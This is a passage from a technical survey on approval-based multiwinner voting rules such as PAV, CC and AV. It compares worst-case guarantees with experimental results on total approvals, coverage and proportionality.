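The mean scores of the three rules at the center of the debate, PAV, sequential PAV and Phragmén's rule, vary little from one set of profiles to another. They are all between 0.957 and 0.982 for total approvals and between 0.948 and 0.967 for coverage. The ranking of the rules does change. For example, Phragmén's rule beats PAV on total approvals in the PrefLib profiles but loses to it in the uniform ones. Most such differences are statistically significant in Lackner and Skowron's test, but even small differences easily reach significance with 10,000 profiles. A difference of half a percent is too small to justify choosing one rule over another.

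CC is much less stable, with 0.81 of the best total approvals on the uniform set and 0.64 on the urn set. This is probably because CC can cover every voter without using all its seats when many voters cast the same ballot. If each drawn ballot goes back into the urn with enough copies to add a fifth of the urn's original contents, fifty voters cast only about 12 different ballots on average, so about 12 members can cover everyone. The other eight seats don't affect coverage, and the tie-breaking order may give them to candidates with few or no approvals.

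Minimax approval voting is the least predictable. Its average coverage was 0.95 on the urn set and 0.63 on the Mallows set. It did worse than CC on total approvals in two sets and better in the other two.

The rules fell into the same groups when there were fewer than 20 seats. In their earlier conference paper, Lackner and Skowron used 243 PrefLib profiles with three to seven seats and 500 uniform profiles with 20 candidates and five seats. They left Phragmén's whole-committee version out of the later experiments because it took too long to compute, but rough tests on smaller elections suggested that it behaves like Monroe's rule.

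### What justified representation cost

To measure the cost of proportionality itself, apart from PAV's own choices, one can look at all the committees that meet a requirement.

Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental View on Committees Providing Justified Representation*, examined how many committees satisfy JR and how much they differ. In one experiment, they generated 500 elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. Each voter approved each candidate independently, with a probability between 0.015 and 0.375. Across their models, a large share of randomly chosen JR committees also satisfied EJR. But the JR committees ranged from good to rather poor, so whether a committee satisfies JR is little guide to its total approvals.

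Elkind and colleagues therefore looked for the best JR committee in each election. They also used 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats, and generated 100 elections from each of three models. In one model, voters approve each candidate independently with probability 0.1. In the other two, voters and candidates are random points on a line of length 1 or in a 1-by-1 square, and voters approve every candidate within a fixed distance (0.054 on the line and 0.195 in the square). In all three models, voters approve about ten candidates each, the number at which Bredereck and colleagues had found JR especially demanding.

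An integer program then found the JR committee with the most approvals, and the best committee that satisfies JR and has the largest possible coverage.

| Model | Approvals lost by requiring JR | Approvals lost by requiring JR and the best coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approvals | 0 | 12% |
| Points on a line | 4% | 21.5% |
| Points in a square | 1.5% | 25% |

The worst-case loss is far larger. In the bad profile for nine seats, with three like-minded voters and six loners, a JR committee gets at most 15 of a possible 27 approvals, a loss of 44%. For ten seats, the size used in the experiment, the same construction gives at most 16 of 30, a loss of 47%.

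Losses varied around the averages in the table. On the line, all 100 elections had a JR committee with at least 85% of the best total, but the number without one grew as the threshold rose above that level. The worst election therefore lost about 15%, nearly four times the average. In the square, JR made no difference until Elkind and colleagues required at least 94% of the best total.

The losses in the last column are for the best committee with full coverage, so they don't depend on how CC breaks ties. Requiring full coverage causes a large loss of approvals in these models. If a committee must already reach at least 80% of the best coverage, adding JR causes no further loss in any of the three models.

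Elkind and colleagues also tested a simple, fast method. It adds the candidate who covers the most new voters until the committee satisfies JR, then adds whoever most improves coverage or total approvals, whichever is further behind. In 52% of the elections with independent approvals, 33% of those on the line and 15% of those in the square, no committee had more approvals than the method's without covering fewer voters. In the other elections, its total approvals were on average 1% to 2.5% below the highest possible for the same coverage.

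These results are compatible with the proof that even coming close to the best JR committee is NP-hard. That proof uses elections built from hard network problems, and there is no reason to expect elections from random points in a square to resemble them. For points on a line, Elkind and colleagues give a fast method that always finds the exact optimum.

### How often committees were proportional

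A rule can also fail to guarantee a requirement and still meet it nearly every time. Faliszewski, Lackner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections*, checked this for 16 rules on 6,000 elections, again with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. They took 1,000 elections from each of six sources:

- one shared ballot of ten names, which voters copy with varying amounts of noise
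- ten shared ballots with no names in common, where each voter copies one of them with noise
- ten parties with ten candidates each, whose voters approve the whole list
- points on a line
- points in a square
- real city budget ballots from Pabulib, ignoring the costs of the projects

The table gives the share of elections in which each rule's committee satisfied EJR.

| Rule | One ballot | Ten ballots | Parties | Line | Square | Pabulib |
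|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAV, sequential PAV, Phragmén's rule, Equal Shares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-geometric | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5-geometric | 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CC | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| AV | 1 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

Only PAV and Equal Shares are guaranteed to satisfy EJR. Sequential PAV can violate even JR, but it satisfied EJR in all 6,000 elections, and so did Phragmén's rule. The test was nontrivial because many of the elections contained groups large enough to claim two or more seats, including 717 of the 1,000 elections with one shared ballot.

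AV's row varies most. On the line, AV's committee satisfied EJR in only 1% of elections, and JR in the same share. Elkind and colleagues, who used almost the same model, found a JR committee with 96% of AV's total approvals on average. So in this setting AV nearly always leaves out a group with a claim to a seat, although a committee that includes such groups usually receives almost as many approvals.

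The row for the 2-geometric rule shows that it satisfied EJR in essentially every election outside the party model. Lackner and Skowron inferred that proportionality doesn't explain why PAV does well, because the 2-geometric rule balances approvals and coverage equally well without being proportional. But the rule was proportional in practice on most of these ballots, so its good results don't settle the question.

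High ratios are least certain in the party model, where Faliszewski and colleagues measured proportionality but not total approvals. Suppose ten seats are to be filled, and one party has 40 voters while six others have ten each. AV gives all ten seats to the large party, for 400 approvals. PAV gives it four seats and the others one each, for 160 + 60 = 220 approvals, a ratio of 0.55. That is almost as low as the 0.53 of the bad profile for ten seats, even though this election has no loners.

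Faliszewski and colleagues also compared the committees that different rules choose. They treated two candidates as similar if mostly the same voters approve them, and measured the distance between two committees by pairing up their members to make the total difference as small as possible. AV, CC and minimax approval voting usually chose the most distinct committees. The proportional rules chose committees similar to one another, between AV's and CC's. When voters and candidates were points on a line, these committees were closer to CC's. On the Pabulib ballots, PAV and sequential PAV chose almost indistinguishable committees.

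Only the Pabulib column is based on real approval ballots, and there even AV satisfied EJR 98% of the time. But all 1,000 of those elections are samples of 100 voters and 100 projects from just 21 city votes, the only ones in the collection with enough voters and projects and an average of at least three approvals per ballot. Where a city had asked for rankings, Faliszewski and colleagues counted every ranked project as approved.

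## Features of ordinary elections that keep the ratio high

In Lackner and Skowron's experiments, PAV averaged at least 96% of the best total approvals, compared with 19% on the bad profile for 100 seats. The bad profile must have some feature that those elections lacked, and one way to identify it is to change the profile one feature at a time.

### One change at a time

In that profile, ten voters all approve the same 100 candidates, and each of the other 90 voters approves one candidate nobody else approves. PAV elects ten of the shared candidates and all 90 of the others, for a total of 190 approvals, while AV elects the 100 shared candidates, for a total of 1,000.

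If the bloc agrees on only 20 candidates, PAV's committee stays the same, but AV elects only 20 shared candidates and fills the other 80 seats with private ones. AV's total falls to 200 + 80 = 280, so PAV's ratio rises to 190/280, or 0.68. The table shows this change and several others.

| Change to the bad profile | PAV's approvals | AV's approvals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 1,000 | 0.19 |
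| The bloc shares 40 candidates | 190 | 460 | 0.41 |
| The bloc shares 20 candidates | 190 | 280 | 0.68 |
| The bloc has 50 voters, with 50 lone voters | 2,550 | 5,000 | 0.51 |
| The bloc has 2 voters, with 98 lone voters | 102 | 200 | 0.51 |
| The 90 lone voters form 45 pairs, each with its own long list | 280 | 1,000 | 0.28 |
| They form 18 groups of five, each with its own long list | 550 | 1,000 | 0.55 |
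| Everyone also approves one of the shared candidates | 361 | 1,090 | 0.33 |
| Everyone also approves four of the shared candidates | 901 | 1,360 | 0.66 |

The last two rows include candidates whom everyone approves. Once PAV has elected one, a private candidate is a lone voter's second approved member and adds only half a point. The bloc's 20th seat also adds half a point (10/20), so the bloc gets 19 or 20 seats instead of ten, depending on how the tie is broken. The table assumes the tie-break that lowers the ratio. With nine candidates whom everyone approves, the ratio is above 0.99.

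A ratio near 0.19 requires a medium-sized bloc of voters who approve enough of the same candidates to fill the committee, while nearly all other voters share no approved candidates with anyone.

Each lone voter in the bad profile also makes up a full seat's share of the electorate. If we double the electorate to 20 bloc voters and 180 lone voters but keep 100 seats, a seat's share becomes two voters. Equal Shares then uses the bloc's budget to elect ten shared candidates and elects no private ones. If AV fills the other 90 seats, they all go to shared candidates, and the ratio is 1. PAV gives the bloc only 19 or 20 seats on the same ballots, for a ratio of 0.23 or 0.24. But Equal Shares with AV leaves all 180 lone voters without a representative.

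Brill and Peters give a less extreme example with 24 voters and 12 seats. Eight voters approve the same 12 candidates, so AV elects all 12, with 96 approvals in total. Four others each approve a private candidate, and the remaining 12 have partly overlapping ballots. The bloc's proportional share is four seats. Equal Shares elects four of the bloc's candidates and five others, then stops with three seats empty because no remaining candidate's supporters have enough budget left. If AV fills those seats, the ratio is 86/96, or 0.90. The Greedy Justified Candidate Rule leaves four seats for AV to fill and reaches 91/96, or 0.95. The bloc ends up with seven seats in the first case and eight in the second, because too few of the other voters agree with one another to fill the remaining seats.

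### Elections with separate parties

When voters split into parties with no candidates in common, we can calculate the loss directly. Suppose each party gets exactly its share of the seats. A party with a share s of the n voters has s × k seats, so it contributes s² × n × k approvals. AV can get at most s_max × n × k, where s_max is the largest party's share. Therefore

ratio ≥ (sum of all the s²) / s_max

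For parties with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the voters, this is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

For a given largest share, the sum of squares is smallest when all the other parties are the same size. With g parties, the lowest value comes when the largest has a share of 1/√g, which gives

ratio ≥ 2/(1 + √g)

This lower bound on the ratio is 0.83 for two parties, 0.67 for four and 0.50 for nine. It is 0.19 for the bad profile, which has 91 parties (the bloc and 90 parties of one voter each). The bound doesn't depend on committee size, so with five parties the ratio is always at least 0.62, even in a parliament of 400 seats. The usual guarantee falls as committees grow only because a larger committee has room for more parties.

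The bound assumes that each party's share is a whole number of seats. With few seats, rounding can push the ratio below the bound. In the three-seat election with groups of 200, 101 and 101, PAV's ratio was 0.67, below the 0.73 that the formula gives for three parties, because rounding gave the largest group about half a seat less than its share. The proof also covers only disjoint parties, while approval ballots let voters support candidates from several.

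### What particular ballots guarantee

Other bounds apply to any ballots but depend on some fact about them. The earlier bound for PAV, for example, depends on a, the most popular left-out candidate's share of the represented voters. For 100 seats, it allows a loss of up to a factor of 11 at a = 0.1 but only 4.5 at a = 0.4. The Greedy Justified Candidate Rule has a better bound of the same kind. Its ratio is at least 1 if the first AV winner it leaves out has the support of 1% of all voters, at least 0.19 if that support is 10%, and at least 0.42 if it is 40%.

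Brill and Peters use a simpler version of this argument for any affordable committee that fills every seat. Each member needs at least n/k supporters to pay for the seat, so the committee has at least n approvals in total. If there are 100 seats and no left-out candidate is approved by more than 3% of voters, electing 100 of them would add at most 3n approvals, so the optimum is at most four times the committee's total.

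Short ballots also limit the loss, whatever the rule. Suppose voters approve d candidates on average, and a share ρ of them approve at least one member of the committee. The committee has at least ρn approvals, and no committee can have more than the dn approvals that voters cast. So

ratio of total approvals ≥ ρ/d

This is especially useful for CC. In Lackner and Skowron's uniform profiles, voters approve three candidates on average. If CC represents 48 of the 50 voters, its ratio is at least 0.96/3 = 0.32, more than six times its guarantee of 0.05 for 20 seats. CC's ratio can fall close to that guarantee only if most voters approve about as many candidates as there are seats.

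Dividing by AV's actual total instead of all the approvals cast gives a tighter lower bound on the ratio. AV gets just under 70 approvals on the uniform profiles. If PAV represents 45 voters, it gets at least 45 approvals, so the ratio is at least 0.64. PAV's measured average on these profiles was 0.962.

Most of the remaining gap arises because candidates differ little in popularity. Let θ be the support of the committee's least popular member divided by the support of the most popular candidate left out. Each member who replaces an AV winner has at least θ times that winner's approvals, so the committee's ratio is at least θ. In the bad profile, a shared candidate has ten supporters and a private one has one, so θ is 0.1. On the uniform profiles, candidates near the cutoff have two or three supporters each. Replacing a candidate who has three with one who has two loses one approval, and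 PAV makes only a few such replacements.

The simulations couldn't have produced the bad profile, because their ballots have two to four names and no bloc could agree on 20 candidates. The worst profile they could produce is much milder. For example, suppose 50 voters are filling 20 seats. Five groups of four voters each approve four candidates of their own, and 15 pairs each approve two of their own. A second seat for a group of four adds 4/2 = 2 points to the PAV score, as much as a first seat for a pair. PAV may therefore elect one candidate from each group and pair, for 20 + 30 = 50 approvals, while AV gets 80, a ratio of 0.625.

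The PrefLib profiles are a better test because voters in some of them are assumed to approve up to 20 candidates, and PAV still averaged 0.969. That fits the explanation that real elections rarely combine a large, closely agreeing bloc with many isolated voters. Averages can't confirm this, so researchers would have to measure the blocs, the length of their shared lists and the overlap among other voters in each profile, then check whether these predict the ratio.

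### Ballots that follow an order

Many voters approve candidates who resemble one another. *Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) argues that models which reflect this habit may be closer to real elections than models that allow any ballot. It describes two such models, which Elkind and Lackner introduced in 2015:

- **Candidate interval.** The candidates can stand in a line, perhaps from left to right, so that every voter approves an unbroken stretch of it.
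- **Voter interval.** The voters can stand in a line so that every candidate's supporters are an unbroken stretch.

Interval preferences alone raise neither the 0.19 ceiling for proportional rules with 100 seats nor AV's coverage guarantee, because the worst-case elections already have both kinds of interval structure. In the bad profile, listing the 100 shared candidates before the private ones makes every ballot an unbroken stretch of candidates, and listing the bloc before the lone voters makes every candidate's supporters an unbroken stretch of voters. Similar orderings exist for any election with separate parties, including the one in which AV represents only 1/k as many voters as it could.

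The results proved for these profiles concern whether good committees exist and how quickly a computer can find them. *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (2021) studies the core, a demanding kind of proportionality. A committee is in the core if, for every set of candidates T, fewer than |T| × n/k voters approve more members of T than of the committee. As of 2025, it was unknown whether such a committee always exists for general ballots, but one does for certain restricted kinds of profile.

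Committees in the core can also have a low ratio. On the bad profile, the core requires all 90 private candidates to be on the committee, as JR does, so a core committee gets at most 190 approvals.

Proportionality results can also depend on whether the candidates or the voters form a line. *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) studies a stronger requirement than EJR, under which every member of a deserving group, rather than at least one, must get enough representatives. Its main negative result still holds when candidates form a line, but an algorithm can achieve an approximate version of the requirement when voters do. Chingoma and colleagues found mostly negative results for their requirement that a committee represent many groups at once.

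Elkind and colleagues define a more general model that includes both. Each voter and each candidate has a position on a line and a radius, and a voter approves a candidate if the distance between them is at most the sum of their radii. The model reduces to candidate intervals when every candidate's radius is zero and to voter intervals when every voter's radius is zero.

Their algorithm finds the JR committee with the most approvals by working along the line. In the basic case, no candidate's range lies inside another's, so a voter who approves two candidates also approves everyone between them. The algorithm therefore only has to check the gap between each new winner and the previous one. If n/k voters approve some candidate in the gap but neither winner, the two can't be consecutive winners. The algorithm stores the best total for each possible latest winner and number of seats filled,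 so it never has to list whole committees. Finding the best JR committee is NP-hard for general ballots but fast here. Even the best JR committee may be poor, as it is on the bad profile.

Under a stricter condition on the line, AV covers at least half of the voters who approve anyone, for any number of seats. The condition is that every ballot is a stretch starting at one end of the line, such as everyone to the left of some point. The two candidates at the ends then cover all of these voters, so one of them has the support of at least half, and AV's most popular winner has at least as much. More generally, if some t candidates cover everyone, AV covers at least 1/t of the voters, so its coverage can fall to 1/k only if it takes at least k candidates to reach everyone.

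Real ballots seldom fit a line perfectly. Chingoma and colleagues allow for a few candidates who don't fit the order. Their algorithm represents as many groups as possible, and its running time grows steeply only with the number of these candidates.

### Independent approvals and bundled ones

*A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (Xia, 2025) studies random elections in which each voter approves each candidate i independently with a fixed probability p_i. The results cover Thiele methods, the rules defined by a list of weights, which include AV, CC and PAV.

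If the k candidates with the highest approval probabilities are clearly defined, AV, CC and PAV all elect exactly those candidates, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. When they do, each rule has a ratio of 1 on both total approvals and coverage.

Suppose two seats are to be filled from three candidates, whom each voter approves independently with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A voter approves at least one of the first two candidates with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.76 for the first and third and 0.7 for the second and third. A voter is also more likely to approve both of the first two candidates than both members of any other pair. The first two therefore have the highest expected score whatever weights a rule puts on a voter's first and second approved members, so in a large electorate they almost always win.

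Xia's proof represents each profile as a point whose coordinates count the voters who cast each possible ballot. Two committees tie for the best score only on flat surfaces in this space. The average profile lies away from the surfaces where the winner changes, and a large random profile almost always lies close to the average. Phragmén's sequential rule needs a different proof, because with two or more seats some of the boundaries between its outcomes are curved.

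If all the probabilities are equal, the rules may elect different committees, but the ratio still approaches 1 because every candidate has nearly the same number of approvals. Xia showed that in this case all committees are very likely to be in the core and to satisfy EJR+. On Lackner and Skowron's uniform profiles, which have 50 voters, a randomly chosen committee would get about 43% of AV's approvals, so PAV's 96% there reflects the quality of the rule. With 5,000 voters, a random committee would get about 90%.

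Whether voters approve candidates independently affects the ratio far more than the size of the electorate does. In the bad profile, 10% of the voters approve each shared candidate and 1% approve each private one. If voters instead decided about each candidate separately with these same probabilities, ballots would still have 10.9 names on average and every candidate would be as popular as before. But in a large enough electorate, PAV would elect the 100 shared candidates, as AV does, and the ratio would be 1. The ratio in the bad profile was 0.19 only because the same ten voters approved all of the shared candidates.

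Drawing whole ballots at random doesn't have this effect. Suppose each voter has a 10% chance of casting the bloc's ballot and a 1% chance of casting each private one. With 10,000 voters, a few private groups are too small to win a seat, and the ratio is about 0.21. With a million voters, the ratio returns to 0.19.

Real voters fall somewhere between deciding independently and casting identical ballots, so we can't use Xia's theorem to predict the ratio in a real election. The theorem does prove that high ratios are typical in one common kind of simulation.

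### Adding a little noise

Perhaps the bad profile is rare because a few unpredictable voters would be enough to disrupt it. Smoothed analysis tests this by starting from the worst possible input and changing it slightly at random. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) traces the method to a 2004 paper by Spielman and Teng, who wanted to avoid both extreme worst cases and unrealistic average ones. Baumeister and colleagues and, independently, Xia brought it into social choice in 2020.

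*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) applies smoothed analysis to elections with ranked ballots and one winner. If a rule satisfies a property with high probability after noise is added, whatever the original votes were, the paper treats the rule as nearly as good as one that always satisfies it. The paper gives conditions under which noise makes violations unlikely and conditions under which they persist. Xia's 2025 paper leaves smoothed analysis of committee elections for future work, but a direct calculation is possible for the bad profile.

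Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 voters are in the bloc and each private candidate has 1,000 supporters. If a random 10% of all approvals are removed, shared candidates have about 9,000 supporters each and private ones about 900. The bloc's 11th seat still adds about 10,000/11 = 909 points to the PAV score, because each bloc voter is a little less likely to approve the new member but also has fewer approved members already. A typical private candidate adds only about 900, so one of them loses a seat to the bloc. A 12th seat for the bloc would add only 833, so the bloc stops at 11. The committee has 11 × 9,000 + 89 × 900 = 179,100 approvals out of a possible 900,000, so the ratio is 0.20.

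| Noise | PAV's ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Remove 10% of approvals | 0.20 |
| Replace 10% of the ballots with three random names each | 0.20 |
| Add 0.1% of the missing approvals | 0.20 |
| Add 1% of the missing approvals | about 0.30 |

The last change is larger than it seems. Voters don't approve most of the 190 candidates, so adding 1% of the missing approvals puts almost two more names on each lone voter's ballot, which had only one.

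The bad profile doesn't depend on exact numbers either. The bloc gets ten seats as long as it is between 10 and 11 times the size of each private group. At 10,900 voters, the ratio is slightly lower, at 0.18. In a large electorate, small random errors therefore barely change the loss. Measured ratios are much higher, and the reason must be that voters seldom form such a pattern, not that the pattern is fragile.

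*Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* (2022) also adds and removes approvals at random in elections with ten seats. It measures how often the winning committee changes and how many members lose their seats. Both can be high even when the ratio doesn't change. In the noisy bad profile, the 100 shared candidates are almost tied, so a different 11 of them may win each time, but the ratio stays at 0.20.

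Noise removes some worst cases. One example is the ten-seat election in which AV represents only the largest of ten groups, now with 1,001 voters in that group and 1,000 in each of the others. If we remove a random 10% of approvals, the resulting differences between candidates' totals are larger than the largest group's one-vote lead, so AV's winners come from several groups and its coverage ratio rises to about 0.7.

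But if the largest group has 1,100 voters, it keeps its lead under the same noise, and AV again gives it all ten seats. The coverage ratio rises only from 0.11 to 0.12, so even with this much noise, AV's guarantee for ten seats can be no higher than about 0.12.

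## How the choice of measure and data raises the observed ratio

Part of the gap between guarantees and experiments comes from how the ratio is measured rather than how people vote. A guarantee is the lowest ratio a rule can have on any profile, while PAV's observed ratio of 0.96 is an average over thousands of profiles.

In the elections that Elkind and colleagues generated from points on a line, the best JR committee's ratio averaged 0.96 and was about 0.85 in the worst election, compared with 0.53 on the bad profile for ten seats. Using the lowest observed ratio instead of the mean therefore closes about a quarter of the gap between the average and the bad profile.

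The whiskers in Lackner and Skowron's boxplots extend to the lowest and highest ratio each rule reached. The four data sets differed mainly in the width of these ranges, and the rules ranked in much the same order on each.

The lowest ratio in a sample can be far above the lowest possible ratio. A sample of 100 elections has a 37% chance of missing a kind of election that makes up 1% of the total. The worst example given earlier, with a ratio of 0.625, needs five groups of four voters, with identical ballots within each group. The chance that any of the 10,000 profiles in the uniform set contains even one such group is about 1 in 4,000.

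### What a random committee would score

How good a ratio of 0.8 is depends on what a random committee would achieve. A committee drawn at random gets, on average, a share k/m of all approvals, where m is the number of candidates. Its expected ratio on total approvals is therefore at least k/m. With six seats and eight candidates, this lower bound is 0.75.

In the uniform set, 50 voters cast about 150 approvals for 100 candidates, so a random committee of 20 receives about 30 of them on average. The best committee receives about 68. This estimate treats each candidate's approvals as a Poisson variable with a mean of 1.5, which gives about 19 candidates three or more approvals. A random committee therefore scores about 0.44.

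To see how much a rule adds, we can subtract the random result from both the rule's total and the best total:

rescaled ratio = (rule's approvals − random committee's) / (best committee's approvals − random committee's)

| Rule, uniform set | Mean ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| PAV | 0.962 | 0.93 |
| 5-geometric | 0.902 | 0.82 |
| Monroe's rule | 0.872 | 0.77 |
| Sequential CC | 0.830 | 0.70 |
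| Minimax approval voting | 0.817 | 0.67 |
| CC | 0.806 | 0.65 |
| Random committee | 0.44 | 0 |

An error of two approvals in the estimate would change these figures by less than 0.01. The rules stay in the same order, but the difference between PAV and CC grows from 0.16 to 0.28. CC's guarantee for 20 seats is 0.05 and its mean is 0.81, and a random committee already accounts for about half of the difference between the two.

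The baseline for coverage is also high, since a random committee represents about 24 of the 50 voters, roughly half as many as the best one. Rescaling the ratio so that a random committee scores 0 and the best scores 1 lowers AV's mean from 0.836 to about two thirds and PAV's from 0.949 to about 0.90.

Researchers who study single-winner elections have long made the same adjustment. Robert Weber introduced it in 1977 under the name "effectiveness", and Samuel Merrill later called it social utility efficiency:

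efficiency = (E[winner's utility] − E[random candidate's utility]) / (E[best candidate's utility] − E[random candidate's utility])

Here a candidate's utility is the sum of their utilities to all voters, and E is the average over many simulated elections. A method that always elects the best candidate scores 100%, and one that picks at random scores 0%.

Even this measure depends on whether utilities are rescaled. Weber used them as drawn, so a narrow majority with mild preferences could outvote a minority with strong ones. With two candidates and a very large electorate, majority voting then has an efficiency of 81.6%. Merrill rescaled each voter's utilities to a common range before measuring efficiency. With two candidates, this makes all voters' preferences equally strong, so the majority's choice is always the best one and the efficiency is 100%.

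Subtracting a random committee's expected score lowers the ratio in the worst cases. In the bad profile for 100 seats, 190 candidates share 1,090 approvals, so a random committee would get 574 on average. PAV's committee gets 190, for a rescaled ratio of −0.90. If 810 candidates with no approvals join the election, the random average falls to 109 and PAV's rescaled ratio rises to 0.09, although its committee hasn't changed. As with measures for the worst-off voter, the result depends on where zero is set.

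*What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) includes another random method, which picks one voter at random and elects exactly the candidates that voter approves. Suppose voters split into separate parties, each with a full list of k candidates. A party with a share s of the n voters is chosen with probability s and then receives s × n × k approvals, so it contributes s² × n × k on average. A proportional committee gets the same amount from the party, as calculated earlier. The two methods therefore can't be told apart by average total approvals alone, although the random voter's committee covers only one party.

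### Approvals taken from rankings

Lackner and Skowron derived the approval ballots for the PrefLib results from rankings, so nobody actually cast them. Some of PrefLib's rankings are Formula 1 race results or search engine output, for which it is hard to say what approval would mean.

Cutting every ranking at the same place makes the bad profile harder to build. For 20 seats, that profile needs only 36 candidates, 20 shared ones and a private one for each of the 16 lone voters. If everyone must approve 20 candidates, each lone voter needs 20 private ones, and the election needs 340 in total. With only a few dozen candidates, their ballots would have to overlap, which raises the ratio. Caiata and colleagues also cut rankings at one place, with each voter approving as many candidates as there are seats.

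In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024), Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues reviewed 163 conference papers and knew of no principled study of which way of cutting rankings into approval ballots is most realistic. They lean toward drawing ballot lengths from a normal distribution. They warn against copying lengths from participatory budgeting, because cities often limit how many projects a voter may approve. Such a limit raises the ratio by itself, since short ballots cap the loss of any committee that represents most voters.

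The sizes of simulated elections are also a compromise. The guide calls elections with 100 to 500 candidates and as many voters the "multiwinner lab". They are large enough to be interesting and small enough to compute, but not particularly realistic. Most of the 35 papers with approval elections used a single source of data.

### The number of seats

Most experiments also fix the number of seats. Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025) varied it in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, treating city budget ballots as committee elections. For the 2022 vote in Warsaw's Praga-Północ district, they estimated the share of all possible committees that satisfy JR and EJR+ at every size. At some sizes only a small fraction satisfied EJR+, and the share satisfying JR jumped up and down as seats were added.

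Across their elections, the two requirements often excluded few committees, but in some real elections they excluded a great many. Earlier simulations had suggested that most committees pass. That result follows partly from the simplest model, in which voters approve candidates independently. *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (2021) proves that in this model, every committee satisfies JR with high probability when the electorate is large. AV's committee then satisfies JR too, so requiring JR loses no approvals, and Elkind and colleagues also measured no loss in that model. In the worst case, as few as m − k + 1 committees satisfy JR, which for ten seats and 100 candidates is 91 out of about 17 trillion.

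Boehmer, Glessen and Peters also measured how much each candidate matters for proportionality, for example by the share of proportional committees that include the candidate. This importance often differed sharply from the candidate's number of approvals. Proportional rules still tended to elect candidates with many approvals, which helps explain why they lose so little of the approval total on such ballots.

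### Which profiles and committees counted

Lackner and Skowron left out of their experiments the profiles where AV or CC alone did very well on both measures, which probably lowered the ratios. On many of these profiles, the most popular candidates already represented nearly everyone, and a rule that balances the two aims would have done well on both. The filter therefore can't be the reason for PAV's ratio of 0.96.

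The experiments' handling of ties, by contrast, can raise the observed ratio. A guarantee is based on the worst tied committee, but the experiments scored an arbitrary one. For CC the difference can be large. If the 30/20/5 election fills five seats, one candidate from each bloc covers all 55 voters, so committees tie however the other two seats are filled.

| Committee that CC may elect | Total approvals | Ratio |
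|---|---|---|
| Three from the bloc of 30, one from each other bloc | 115 | 0.88 |
| Two from each of the larger blocs, one from the smallest | 105 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 108 tied committees | 91.7 | 0.71 |
| One from each larger bloc, three from the smallest | 65 | 0.50 |

By the definition, CC's ratio on this profile is 0.50. A program that breaks ties in favor of low candidate numbers would report 0.88. Caiata and colleagues tested a version of CC that breaks ties by the number of voters with two approved members, then three, and so on. This version elects the committee in the second row.

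The ties also affected which profiles survived the filter, since a luckier choice among CC's committees could have lifted CC above the 0.9 cutoff.

### Voters and nominators who adapt

Every experiment so far has taken the ballots as given, but people respond to the rule in use. City budget ballots, for instance, come from elections that mostly used some form of funding projects in order of votes. Running PAV on them assumes that voters would have marked the same projects under PAV.

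Voters might not report every candidate they approve of, because PAV gives less weight to voters who already have members they approve of on the committee. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) studies voters who withhold support from an option that will win anyway, to gain influence on other decisions. Most Thiele methods, the family that includes PAV, reward this when voters decide several issues.

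The same move can create the bad profile. In the version where all 100 voters approve nine of the bloc's candidates, PAV's ratio is above 0.99. PAV fills at least 99 of the 100 seats with the bloc's candidates, so the committee usually includes those nine but not a given lone voter's private candidate. If one lone voter leaves the nine off the ballot, the private candidate adds a full point to the PAV score instead of a tenth and wins a seat. The other voters' approvals keep the nine on the committee, so it now has ten members this voter actually approves of.

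All 90 lone voters have the same incentive. If they all act on it, their ballots become exactly the bad profile and the ratio drops to 0.19. PAV then elects ten of the bloc's 100 candidates, but the ballots don't indicate which nine everyone likes. If PAV happens to elect those nine, the committee has 1,000 of a possible 1,810 approvals based on the voters' real opinions, a ratio of 0.55. If it elects ten others, the ratio is 0.10.

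This trick doesn't help voters under AV as long as they like all their approved candidates equally. When they don't, a shorter ballot can help under AV too. *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2019) describes an experiment with human subjects. In one scenario, five candidates compete for three seats. C and D have four votes each, and A, B and E have one each. The subject gains 0.25 if E wins, 0.10 if B wins, 0.05 if A wins and nothing from C or D. If the subject approves A, B and E, the three tie for the last seat, which goes to A. If the subject approves only E, E wins the seat. The researchers expected subjects to rely on rules of thumb, such as approving only their one or two favorites, rather than work out the best ballot.

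Widespread trimming of this kind would raise the measured ratio. If every voter approves a single candidate, AV, CC and PAV all elect the k candidates with the most approvals, and each has a ratio of 1 on both measures. But the ballots then omit the other candidates whom voters find acceptable, so the ratio doesn't measure how well the committee would do if the ballots included them.

The ratio also depends on how many candidates are nominated. In the bad profile, a bloc of ten voters has a reason to nominate 100 similar candidates under AV, because it would win only 20 seats if it nominated 20. Under PAV the bloc wins ten seats either way, but the longer list lowers PAV's ratio from 0.68 to 0.19 because it raises AV's total and leaves PAV's committee unchanged.

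### What the guarantees still predict

Despite these differences, guarantees sort rules much as the averages do. To check this, we can group 11 of the rules in Lackner and Skowron's experiments by how quickly their guarantee on total approvals falls as committees grow:

- PAV, sequential PAV, Phragmén's sequential rule and Sainte-Laguë approval voting, whose guarantees fall roughly like 1/√k
- the geometric rules with p = 1.5, 2 and 5, whose guarantees fall faster
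- Monroe's rule, CC and sequential CC, with a guarantee of 1/k
- minimax approval voting, with a guarantee of zero

There are 43 pairs of rules from different groups. The rule with the better guarantee also had the higher mean in 38 of these pairs on the PrefLib profiles, 36 on the Mallows profiles and 35 on each of the other two sets.

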